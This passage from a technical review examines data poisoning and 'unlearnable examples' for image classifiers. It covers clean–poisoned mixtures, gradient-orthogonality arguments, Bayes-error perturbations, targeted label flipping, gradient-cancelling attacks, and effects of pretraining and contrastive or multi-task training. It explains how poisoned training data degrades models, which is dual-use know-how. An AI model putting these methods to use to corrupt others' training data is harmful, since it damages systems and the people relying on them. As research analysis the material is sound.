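None of the three methods does noticeable harm. When 80% of the data is poisoned, adding the 40,000 poisoned images changes accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.7 points. At 90%, training on any of the three mixtures gives higher accuracy than training on the clean 10% alone.

Liu and colleagues found much the same for PIL, their method based on a linear surrogate. A network trained on 40% of the clean images, repeated to fill a full-sized training set, reached 88.56% accuracy. Adding the other 60% with PIL perturbations gave 88.43% and 89.71% in two runs. Accuracy fell steeply only when more than 80% of the images were perturbed, and it fell just as steeply for networks trained on the clean part alone. They estimate that adding 45,000 PIL images improves accuracy less than adding 5,000 clean images.

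These baselines are imprecise. In the same paper's FGSM experiments, controls with 40% clean images scored between 83.95% and 87.69%, so a difference of a few points between a mixture and its control may be due to chance.

However, networks do seem to learn something from some poisoned images. With 90% of the data perturbed, networks trained on Liu and colleagues' mixtures reached 82.47% accuracy for self-ensemble protection, 80.40% for targeted adversarial poisoning and 79.55% for autoregressive noise, but only 70.37% for error-minimising noise. The controls averaged about 71%, and the best of them reached 77.96%. This agrees with the results of refitting the last layer, where adversarial poisoning and autoregressive noise left much better features than error-minimising noise did.

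### Poisoning whole classes

Yu and colleagues also perturbed every training image of one, three or five randomly chosen classes. With error-minimising noise on one class, accuracy was 2.4% on clean test images of that class and 94.6% on the other nine. Synthetic linear noise gave 2.7% and 94.7%. With five classes poisoned, accuracy was about 3% on those classes and above 93% on the other five for both kinds of noise.

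An accuracy of 2% on birds is what we would expect if the poisoned images taught the network nothing about the class. A network that had never seen an image labelled "bird" would never answer "bird", so its accuracy on birds would be zero. Scoring below the 10% that guessing would give therefore does not necessarily mean that the poisoned images did active harm.

If only the bird images are perturbed, clean images of other classes do not help the network recognize birds, because it can classify those images without learning what a bird looks like. They may even make the network worse at recognizing birds, because it can learn that an unperturbed image is not a bird, and clean test images of birds are unperturbed. When Liu and colleagues applied PIL to the bird class alone, the network's predictions for clean birds were uncertain and almost random, while the other classes were largely unaffected.

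The same approach works on faces. Yu and colleagues trained a network to identify 10,575 people and added synthetic linear noise to all the training photographs of 50 of them. The network identified these 50 people in 13.6% of their clean test photographs, and everyone else in over 80%. Huang and colleagues had reported about 16% for error-minimising noise. A small group can therefore protect itself in a large dataset if it perturbs all its photographs. The CIFAR-10 mixtures suggest that even a few clean photographs of the same person would weaken this protection, but the face experiment did not test that.

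### The gradient-orthogonality theorem

Liu and colleagues explain the mixture results with a short theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of poisoned images, and $L_u$ and $L_c$ the average losses on the poisoned and clean images. The total training loss is

$$L=\alpha L_u+(1-\alpha)L_c.$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L$. If the step is small, the clean loss changes by approximately the product of its own gradient and this movement:

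$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big].$$

Suppose that the two gradients are orthogonal, so that $\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u=0$. The poisoned term disappears, leaving

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2.$$

The clean loss then falls as if the network were training on clean images alone with a learning rate of $(1-\alpha)\eta$. If 80% of the images are poisoned, each step makes a fifth as much progress as a step on clean data. Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearnable examples neither help nor hinder learning from clean ones.

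The theorem describes a single step from a given set of parameters. The poisoned images also move the parameters, which can change the size of the clean gradient at the next step. So even if the gradients were orthogonal at every step, the network might not reach the same parameters as it would with clean training. The theorem also covers only the loss on clean training images, not accuracy on new ones.

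### Whether the gradients are orthogonal

To check the assumption, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on unlearnable datasets and compared two gradients for each batch, one from the clean images and one from their perturbed versions. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the two gradients.

| Noise | Start | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 9 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
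| Error-minimising | 0.65 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic linear | 0.70 | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| PIL | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Robust error-minimising | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.87 | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Neural tangent | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.61 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Adversarial, targeted | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
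| Self-ensemble protection | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.33 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Autoregressive | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.19 | −0.04 |

The theorem requires orthogonality throughout training, but the gradients start with a similarity of about 0.65. For five of the eight methods, they point in almost the same direction during the first epoch. Nearly all the similarities are close to zero only by epochs 9 and 10.

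A similarity near 1 means that the network is not yet responding to the perturbation, so training on a perturbed image has much the same effect as training on a clean one. The similarity stays near 1 longest for autoregressive noise, adversarial poisoning and self-ensemble protection, the three kinds of poison that helped most when added to the clean tenth of the data. The table is therefore more consistent with the idea that some poisoned images are useful early in training than with the theorem's assumption.

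The measurements also come from networks trained only on poisoned data, while the theorem is about mixtures, in which the network continues to learn about the content of the pictures from the clean images. The clean and poisoned images in a mixture are also different photographs, not two versions of the same one.

The length of the gradients matters as well as their direction. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity and $r$ the length of the poisoned gradient divided by that of the clean one. The formula for a single step then becomes

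$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2\big[(1-\alpha)+\alpha rc\big].$$

With 80% of the images poisoned and gradients of equal length, the bracket is 0.2 if the clean and poisoned gradients are orthogonal. At the initial similarity of 0.65, it is 0.72. The poisoned images contribute 0.52 of this and the clean ones 0.2, so the poisoned images contribute more to learning. Progress stops only if the similarity falls to −0.25.

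However, if the poisoned gradient is a hundredth as long as the clean one, the bracket is close to 0.2 whatever the angle between them. Gradient starvation probably shrinks the poisoned gradient once the network has learned the perturbations, which could explain why poisoned images add so little even if the two gradients aren't orthogonal. Measuring the gradients' lengths and the angle between them in a network trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images would test this.

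### Unlearnable data designed to harm a mixture

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a very different result in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. They trained a network on half of CIFAR-10 and measured 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised accuracy to 92.51%, while adding it with their own perturbations lowered accuracy to 69.68%.

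Their method tries to raise the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\big].$$

It is zero if every image has only one possible label, and high if very similar images often have different labels. Since the true probabilities are unknown, Zhang and colleagues estimate them from each image's neighbours:

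$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=c}s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)}.$$

The similarity $s$ is higher when the features that a ResNet-18 computes from two images are closer. The estimate for "cat" is the share of cats among an image's neighbours, with the nearest ones counting most. Projected gradient ascent then changes the images, within the standard budget of 8/255, so that neighbours have different labels more often. To prepare a mixture of clean and poisoned data, the method can change only the images to be poisoned.

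On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453. A network trained only on the perturbed images reached 28.12% accuracy, whereas most older methods reduce accuracy further. The new method has an advantage only when the training data mixes perturbed and clean images.

A possible reason is that most perturbations create an easy shortcut by making images of the same class easier to group together, whereas increasing the Bayes error works against such a shortcut by mixing images of different classes. If a perturbed cat has nearly the same features as a clean dog, the two images pull the network in opposite directions, so the poisoned images could keep producing a large gradient that conflicts with the clean one.

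This explanation is incomplete, because adversarial poisoning also moves images towards other classes, yet Yu and colleagues found that a network trained on a half-clean mixture still reached 92.2% accuracy. Adversarial perturbations follow a regular pattern that a network can learn, and perturbations that depend on an image's neighbours may be less regular. ENTF, which entangles the features of different classes, is a closer comparison, but Zhu and colleagues found it nearly harmless under ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they trained the feature extractor or whether they recomputed the perturbations for each mixture, and either could affect the result.

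The word "provably" in the title is too strong. The proof shows that the estimated Bayes error does not decrease if the steps are small enough, but it does not cover networks that learn different features from the extractor's. People can still recognise the perturbed pictures, so the best possible classifier of the images themselves is very unlikely to misclassify a quarter of them.

A high Bayes error in the training data also does not limit accuracy on clean test images. Suppose every image in a two-class dataset has one correct label, and someone reverses a random 20% of the labels. The Bayes error of the training data rises from 0 to 0.2, but the best rule for predicting those labels is unchanged and still classifies every clean image correctly.

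The evidence that these perturbations can harm training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data therefore comes from the experiment rather than the proof. A loss of more than 21 points is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but it contradicts what other groups found with other perturbations, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Random and chosen label errors

Wrong labels put poisoned images in direct conflict with clean ones. *A random error* need not change the best rule, though. If a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in a ten-class dataset changes to other classes at random, the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of image as long as

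$$1-\rho>\frac{\rho}{9},$$

or $\rho<0.9$. The errors pull in different directions and partly cancel. A deep network can still lose accuracy by memorising them, so this calculation does not predict how much damage a given fraction will do.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes label flipping as the usual way to study general performance loss. Its experiments use logistic regression, linear support vector machines and random forests on two simple image datasets, so they are not direct evidence about deep networks.

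Label errors can do more damage with fewer changes when they all replace one class with the same other class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", or 0.5% of the training set, caused the classifier to mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so the 48 changed labels covered roughly a sixth of them. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

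Errors on a class that makes up a fraction $\beta$ of the test data can reduce overall accuracy by at most $\beta$, or about 3 points here. If the original classifier had recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them after poisoning should have lowered accuracy by almost that much. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the original classifier already missed many trucks, or that the poisoned one improved on other classes.

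### Optimised poison in small amounts

To reduce accuracy across all classes with a small amount of data, an attacker has to outweigh many clean images with a few poisoned ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, do this with gradient cancelling. Their attacker adds new images to an otherwise clean training set, in four steps:

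1. Take a network trained on clean data and change its parameters directly so that its accuracy falls. These parameters, $w$, are the target.
2. Compute the average gradient $g_{\text{clean}}$ of the clean training images at $w$.
3. Start from copies of some training images, keep their labels, and alter their pixels until their average gradient $g_{\text{poison}}$ cancels the clean one.
4. Add the altered images to the training set and train a new network from scratch.

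If the number of poisoned images is $\varepsilon_d$ times the number of clean ones, the third step aims for

$$g_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon_d\,g_{\text{poison}}=0.$$

If the poisoned gradient cancels the clean one at $w$, the total gradient is zero and doesn't push training away from those parameters if training reaches them. With $\varepsilon_d=0.03$, the poisoned gradient must point opposite to the clean one and be about 33 times as long. By contrast, the gradients of unlearnable data become orthogonal or shrink toward zero.

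Some targets are out of reach unless the attacker adds enough data. For two-class logistic regression, let $t$ be an example's margin under the target, which is negative when the target misclassifies it. The product of $w$ and the example's gradient is

$$-\frac{t}{1+e^t}.$$

This can be arbitrarily large for misclassified examples but never falls below about −0.28. Each poisoned example can therefore cancel at most 0.28 of the clean data's average in this direction, which gives the condition

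$$\varepsilon_d\ge\frac{w\cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{0.28}.$$

If the target misclassifies every clean example with a margin of −1, the clean average is 0.73, and the attacker needs about 2.6 poisoned examples for each clean one. With a margin of −0.1, the average is 0.052, and about 0.19 poisoned examples per clean one are enough. Both targets have zero accuracy, but reaching the one that is only slightly wrong about each example takes far fewer poisoned examples. For deep networks, Lu and colleagues derive a similar condition that is necessary but may not be sufficient.

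They tested the attack on a ResNet-18 that reached 94.95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for this attack, for TGDA (an earlier attack on neural networks), and for gradient matching (which aligns only the directions of gradients).

| Poisoned images as a share of clean ones | Gradient cancelling | TGDA | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
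| 3% | 13.73 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| 10% | 16.40 | 6.28 | 7.62 |
| 100% | 18.33 | 17.21 | 9.80 |

The clean training set contained 35,000 images, and adding just 1,050 poisoned ones lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. Adding 33 times as many lowered it by less than 5 points more, mainly because the target was only 21.69 points less accurate than the clean network. On TinyImageNet, which has smaller versions of ImageNet photographs, adding poisoned images equal to 3% of the clean set lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy by 13.22 points from 66.65%.

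These poisoned images are more than faint alterations of photographs. The main MNIST results allow pixel values outside the range of real images. Restricting them to that range reduced the loss for a convolutional network from 9.55 to 5.87 points with 3% poison. The CIFAR-10 results seem to have used unrestricted values too, in which case the same restriction would probably reduce the damage there.

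This makes Zhang and colleagues' result more surprising. With half the training images poisoned, their perturbations lowered accuracy by 21.48 points while changing no colour value by more than 8/255. Gradient cancelling lowered it by 18.33 points at the same proportion, even though it didn't have to keep its images close to the originals.

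## Changing the starting weights, the training objective or the task

Most experiments on unlearnable data vary the perturbation but keep the same training setup, in which a network starts from random weights and learns the labels of a single task. If the harm depends on which features a network learns most easily, changing the starting weights, the training objective or the task should change the harm, even when the images stay the same.

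### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Many practitioners start with weights pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and fine-tune the network on their own data. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent. BAIT is their own method, designed for pretrained networks.

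| Training data | Random starting weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | not reported | 84.10 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Synthetic linear noise | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| Game-theoretic method | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 |

When models were trained on transferable unlearnable examples, starting from pretrained weights raised accuracy from near chance to within 1.4 points of clean training. The failure therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the images. Linear separability doesn't predict which perturbations still impair training from pretrained weights, because transferable unlearnable examples and synthetic linear noise are both separable by design but differ in this respect.

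The theory of gradient starvation suggests why pretraining can weaken the effect of the perturbation. A pretrained network already has features that respond to object parts such as wings and wheels, so a new last layer can fit many labels quickly. This lowers the loss before the network learns to detect the perturbation, which leaves little gradient for learning it. Usually the perturbation is learned first and leaves little gradient for the semantic features. In Li and colleagues' runs with error-minimising noise, training and clean test accuracy rose together, as this account predicts.

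Pretraining on similar pictures should then help more than pretraining on unrelated ones. With transferable unlearnable examples, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.26% for a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 49.00% for one pretrained on pictures of house numbers. With error-minimising noise, the corresponding accuracies were 48.58% and 28.33%. The paper gives no clean-data results for these starting weights, so some of the difference may arise because CIFAR-100 is better preparation for CIFAR-10 even without the added noise.

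A pretrained network that does well after training on perturbed pictures has probably learned from them, because adding such pictures to clean data improves its accuracy. A pretrained network fine-tuned on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 67.57% accuracy. Adding the other nine tenths in perturbed form raised this to 77.28% with error-minimising noise and 82.97% with transferable unlearnable examples. For networks trained from scratch, adding pictures with error-minimising noise to clean data raised accuracy little.

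### Freezing early or late layers

In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze some of the four groups of residual blocks in a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on unlearnable CIFAR-10 to examine which pretrained layers matter. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | From scratch | Groups 3 and 4 frozen | Group 1 frozen | Groups 1 and 2 frozen |
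|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.40 | 93.42 | 95.21 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47 | 43.15 | 55.48 | 64.93 |
| Neural tangent attack | 11.83 | 14.57 | 29.34 | 67.12 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.25 | 24.83 | 29.38 | 45.76 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91 | 12.41 | 33.61 | 79.27 |

With autoregressive noise, a network whose later layers were frozen at their pretrained weights did no better than one trained from scratch. Its early layers must have learned to pass on the perturbation in a form the later layers could use. Dang and colleagues had also found that clean early layers help most, but they had trained those layers on clean versions of the same images, while the frozen weights here came from other data.

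These experiments don't include a pretrained network with every layer trainable, so they can't separate the effect of loading pretrained weights from that of freezing them. Li and colleagues tested such a network, but their results are hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues. Under robust error-minimising noise, Li and colleagues' fully trainable network reached 74.46% accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' partly frozen networks reached no more than 45.76%.

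The fine-tuning itself may explain the difference. Li and colleagues used a small learning rate of 0.001, and their network reached only 84.10% accuracy on clean data, about ten points lower than Wang and colleagues' networks. Their network probably stayed closer to its pretrained weights and so had less opportunity to learn the perturbation. Neither paper varies the learning rate to check this.

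### Whether early layers filter out the perturbation

Wang and colleagues propose that pretrained early layers act as a filter. In a network with frozen early layers, the features of a clean image and its perturbed version had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two groups of blocks. In a network trained from scratch on unlearnable data, the similarity fell steadily with depth.

The high similarity is weaker evidence of filtering than it seems. An image of medium brightness has a length of about 27.7, and the standard budget allows a perturbation of length 1.74, or 6% of that. If the perturbation is perpendicular to the image, the clean and perturbed pixels have a similarity of 0.998. A similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a perpendicular change of about 20%, so a value just above 0.98 would be compatible with some amplification. The comparison does show that the pretrained layers amplify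 the perturbation less than layers trained on it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the filtering to frequency. They argue that pretrained filters respond weakly to fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy in broad patterns, while the perturbations have relatively more in fine detail. *FUSE*, a 2026 paper on perturbations that cover the whole frequency range, also reports that existing methods fail once a low-pass filter removes fine detail.

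However, frequency does not explain the differences between methods. Moderate JPEG compression, which also removes fine detail, restored accuracy to over 82% for both autoregressive and robust error-minimising noise. With frozen layers, accuracy was 79.27% for autoregressive noise but only 45.76% for robust error-minimising noise, although it should have recovered for both if frozen layers worked in the same way as compression.

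The frozen layers also let through perturbations computed specifically for them. When Wang and colleagues gave the surrogate the same pretrained weights as the trainer's network, accuracy fell to about 28%. It was 45% or higher when the trainer's network used other pretrained weights. The layers therefore respond weakly to patterns optimised for other networks, rather than blocking faint patterns in general.

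Another experiment made the early layers more semantic by attaching small classifiers to them during pretraining on CIFAR-100. With error-minimising noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.71% to 72.04%, and to 80.57% when the extra classifiers had the largest weight. These gains fit the filtering account, but they could also mean that the new early layers were simply better at recognising images, since there are no results on clean data for comparison.

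### Perturbations that survive pretraining

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, changes how the surrogate trains. The surrogate must fit the labels while keeping its early features on perturbed images similar to those that a frozen reference network computes from the clean ones. The comparison uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of channels respond together but not where in the image. The perturbation is optimised only to lower the classification loss, so the constraint affects it indirectly, through a surrogate with more natural early layers.

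When the first convolution and the first group of blocks were frozen at ImageNet weights, the method reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 46.88% to 66.77% for seven other methods. Its protection is still partial, because accuracy rose to 55.29% with the most semantic early layers.

BAIT does more damage in Li and colleagues' tests. It gives each class a perturbation that must make pictures of other classes look like its own class to the surrogate. With $x^i$ for an image of class $i$, and $\delta^j$ and $y^j$ for the perturbation and label of a different class $j$, the objective is

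$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training on perturbed images with their real labels. The left-hand part resembles Liu and colleagues' moved-perturbation test, used here as a goal for the data owner. The perturbation must determine the model's prediction whatever the image shows. In practice, the program simulates one training step ahead and then updates the perturbations.

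BAIT's success seems to depend more on the requirement to override other pictures than on a pretrained surrogate. Using a pretrained surrogate to generate ordinary error-minimising noise lowered accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%. On CIFAR-100, BAIT reduced accuracy to 22.83% with a randomly initialised surrogate and 20.77% with a pretrained one. BAIT's perturbations are class-wise, though, and Li and colleagues did not test them against orthogonal projection, which removes the effect of simpler class-wise noise almost completely.

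### Contrastive training without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network without class labels. It makes two views of each image by randomly cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give both views similar features. SimCLR, a common version, also trains the network to give views of different images different features. A linear classifier then learns to predict classes from these features using labelled images.

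A shortcut for this objective has to identify the individual image, not its class. If every image contains its own faint pattern, the network can match two views of an image by the pattern and ignore the content. Under supervised training these patterns are useless, because the cat images share no pattern and a new cat image has a different one. A class-wise pattern separates cats from dogs, but cannot distinguish one cat image from the 4,999 others in the CIFAR-10 training set.

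In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared both kinds of perturbation. The table gives their clean test accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent. MoCo and SimSiam are two other contrastive methods. The contrastive noise comes from a method by He, Zha and Katabi. For this noise and for transferable examples, the data owner used the same contrastive method as the trainer. This produces three datasets, so the supervised results are given as a range.

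| Training data | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.79 | 90.04 | 89.90 | 90.59 |
| Error-minimising noise | 14.74 | 89.79 | 89.18 | 91.43 |
| Synthetic linear noise | 19.23 | 88.93 | 89.32 | 91.54 |
| Contrastive noise | 92.62–93.50 | 47.78 | 44.24 | 30.43 |
| Transferable examples | 10.03–10.67 | 52.38 | 63.38 | 35.57 |

Contrastive noise lowered supervised accuracy by less than 1.2 points, so it gave the supervised network no useful shortcut. Ren and colleagues also show t-SNE plots in which perturbations of different classes are mixed, but fitting a linear model directly to the noise would better test whether it carries any class signal.

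Error-minimising noise may be harmless under contrastive training because the augmentations remove the shortcut, whatever the objective. Contrastive methods usually apply strong colour changes and sometimes greyscale, and greyscale alone removed nearly all the harm from this noise in Liu and colleagues' supervised tests. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) supports this possibility. It reports that supervised training with contrastive augmentations partly mimics contrastive training, and uses stronger augmentations to produce perturbations that work against both. The same explanation does not apply to the failure of contrastive noise under supervised training, because supervised augmentations are milder.

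Transferable unlearnable examples combine an image-specific pattern with a class signal. The data owner minimises the contrastive loss plus a term that measures how much the perturbations of different classes overlap. For classes $i$ and $j$, this term is

$$\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{i,j}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of a class's perturbations from their centre and $d_{i,j}$ is the distance between the two centres. If both spreads are 0.5 and the centres are 2 apart, the term is 0.5. Moving the centres to a distance of 4 halves it. The method averages the term over all pairs of classes.

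Adding the class signal reduced supervised accuracy to chance, but made the noise less effective against contrastive training. Accuracy was about 5 points higher than with pure contrastive noise for SimCLR and SimSiam, and 19 points higher for MoCo. The noise may be less effective because both signals have to share the same budget.

Transferable examples also work when their perturbations are moved to other pictures. When Ren and colleagues exchanged perturbations between images of the same class, supervised accuracy stayed near 10%, whereas with error-minimising noise it rose from 15.88% to 30.74%. However, transferable examples hardly affected Li and colleagues' pretrained networks, so noise that transfers between pictures and training objectives does not necessarily transfer to different starting weights.

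### Several tasks at once

A class-wise pattern gives no direct information about the depth of each pixel or the outline of an object, so a network that also has to predict these must learn something about the image, even after it has fitted the class labels.

Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-based network on four tasks from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes: scene classification, keypoint detection, depth estimation and segmentation. Error-minimising noise, one-pixel shortcuts and autoregressive noise caused no clear loss of performance on any task. Compared with clean training, they changed performance about as little as random noise did. Error-minimising noise computed for the combined loss of two tasks was no more effective at impairing training.

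Surprisingly, even scene classification remained intact. The other tasks could preserve semantic features in the shared layers, but the classification layer could still use the perturbation, as it often does with natural shortcuts. Perhaps the perturbations never became an effective shortcut on these photographs. Training a network on scene classification alone, with the same perturbed images, would show whether the other tasks prevented the damage.

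Multi-task training does not always defeat unlearnable data. *MTL-UE* (2025) designs perturbations for several tasks at once and reports that they cause consistent damage across four datasets and five architectures. One example is a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Each attribute label applies to the whole image, so a perturbation can encode it more easily than a depth for every pixel. The method also supports pixel-level tasks.

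Perturbations can also do harm in a task they were not made for. Li and colleagues added BAIT perturbations computed on CIFAR-10 to a segmentation dataset. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 80.9% to 40.0% for aeroplanes and from 84.4% to 60.4% for birds, but rose from 35.6% to 49.0% for bicycles. *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that most perturbations become much weaker on unseen data or tasks.

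### Sharpness of the loss

Ye and colleagues use their account of flat regions in the training loss to explain both the failure of poisoned classifiers and the multi-task results. They measure the sharpness of a layer with parameters $\theta_l$ as

$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le 0.05}\big|L(\theta_l+v)-L(\theta_l)\big|,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the training data and $v$ is a change to that layer alone. Ten optimisation steps search for the worst change, and the measurement is repeated during training.

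They then use clean training to set a threshold between "learnable" and "unlearnable" parameters. The unlearnable distance is the average number of learnable parameters in the poisoned network divided by the number in the clean one. A value of 1 means both networks have the same number of learnable parameters, and a lower value is supposed to mean less learnable data. The table gives their results for ResNet-18.

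| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 distance | ImageNet subset accuracy (%) | ImageNet subset distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shortcut | 11.98 | 0.157 | 3.30 | 1.430 |
| Error-minimising noise | 26.52 | 0.187 | 1.20 | 0.011 |
| DeepConfuse | 18.51 | 0.301 | 5.00 | 1.828 |
| Synthetic linear noise | 10.23 | 0.343 | 4.40 | 1.796 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 30.26 | 0.464 | 4.90 | 1.280 |
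| Adversarial poisoning | 29.85 | 1.639 | 1.20 | 2.269 |

Training can fail without flatness. On the ImageNet subset, five of the six methods gave distances above 1, yet accuracy was at most 5%, compared with 69.13% for clean training. Ye and colleagues don't count adversarial poisoning as true unlearnable data because the model's parameters keep changing during training, but the other four methods with distances above 1 include ordinary shortcuts.

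Flatness does not seem to be sufficient either. Under adversarial training, the distance for error-minimising noise fell from 0.187 to 0.120, which should mean that the data had become even less learnable. But Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training restores most of the accuracy lost to this noise.

The comparison of architectures also uses the wrong baseline for adversarial poisoning and the one-pixel shortcut. It divides the distances for networks other than ResNet-18 by the value for the clean ResNet-18. Dividing by the value for the clean ResNet-50 instead raises ResNet-50's one-pixel distance from 0.340 to about 1.64. These figures therefore do not show which architectures resist poisoning.

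Where sharpness is low, it is probably a result of fitting the perturbation rather than the cause of poor learning. Cross-entropy is almost flat once a network predicts the training labels confidently, so fitting an easy perturbation lowers both the sharpness and the gradient. Networks also reach a low training loss quickly on unlearnable data, which they could not do if flat regions had prevented learning from the start. Li and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this order of events. With error-minimising noise, the weights of a network trained from scratch moved little, while those of a pretrained network moved about as far as in clean training.

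To show that sharpness affects clean accuracy, researchers would have to change the sharpness while leaving the perturbation in place, and then measure clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues did not do this. In their multi-task analysis, they found that the sharpness patterns of different tasks were about equally similar with and without error-minimising noise, which describes the noise's failure without explaining it.

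### Text, image generators and large models

Text has no direct counterpart to a change of 8/255 per colour value, because replacing a word is a discrete and often visible edit. Applying results on faint image patterns to text therefore requires new experiments. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 review finds that researchers have mainly applied error-raising noise to image classification and image generation. The review's own experiments include text, but they test whether small weight changes can recover hidden knowledge rather than why a network failed to learn it.

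Several methods in the review try to stop a diffusion model from imitating a person or an artist's style by raising the error it makes when it removes noise from a protected picture. They succeed if the model generates worse or less faithful pictures. This outcome is not comparable with a fall in classification accuracy, and it does not show that the model learned a shortcut.

The networks in these fine-tuning, contrastive and multi-task experiments are far smaller than current large language models, and most of the datasets are small image benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that pretrained vision transformers resisted perturbed data better than convolutional networks, reaching over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 perturbed by transferable unlearnable examples. They attribute this to richer pretrained features. Larger pretrained models might resist even better for the same reason, but these experiments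 do not test whether perturbed data impair a model with billions of parameters, either during fine-tuning or when the data form a small part of its pretraining.
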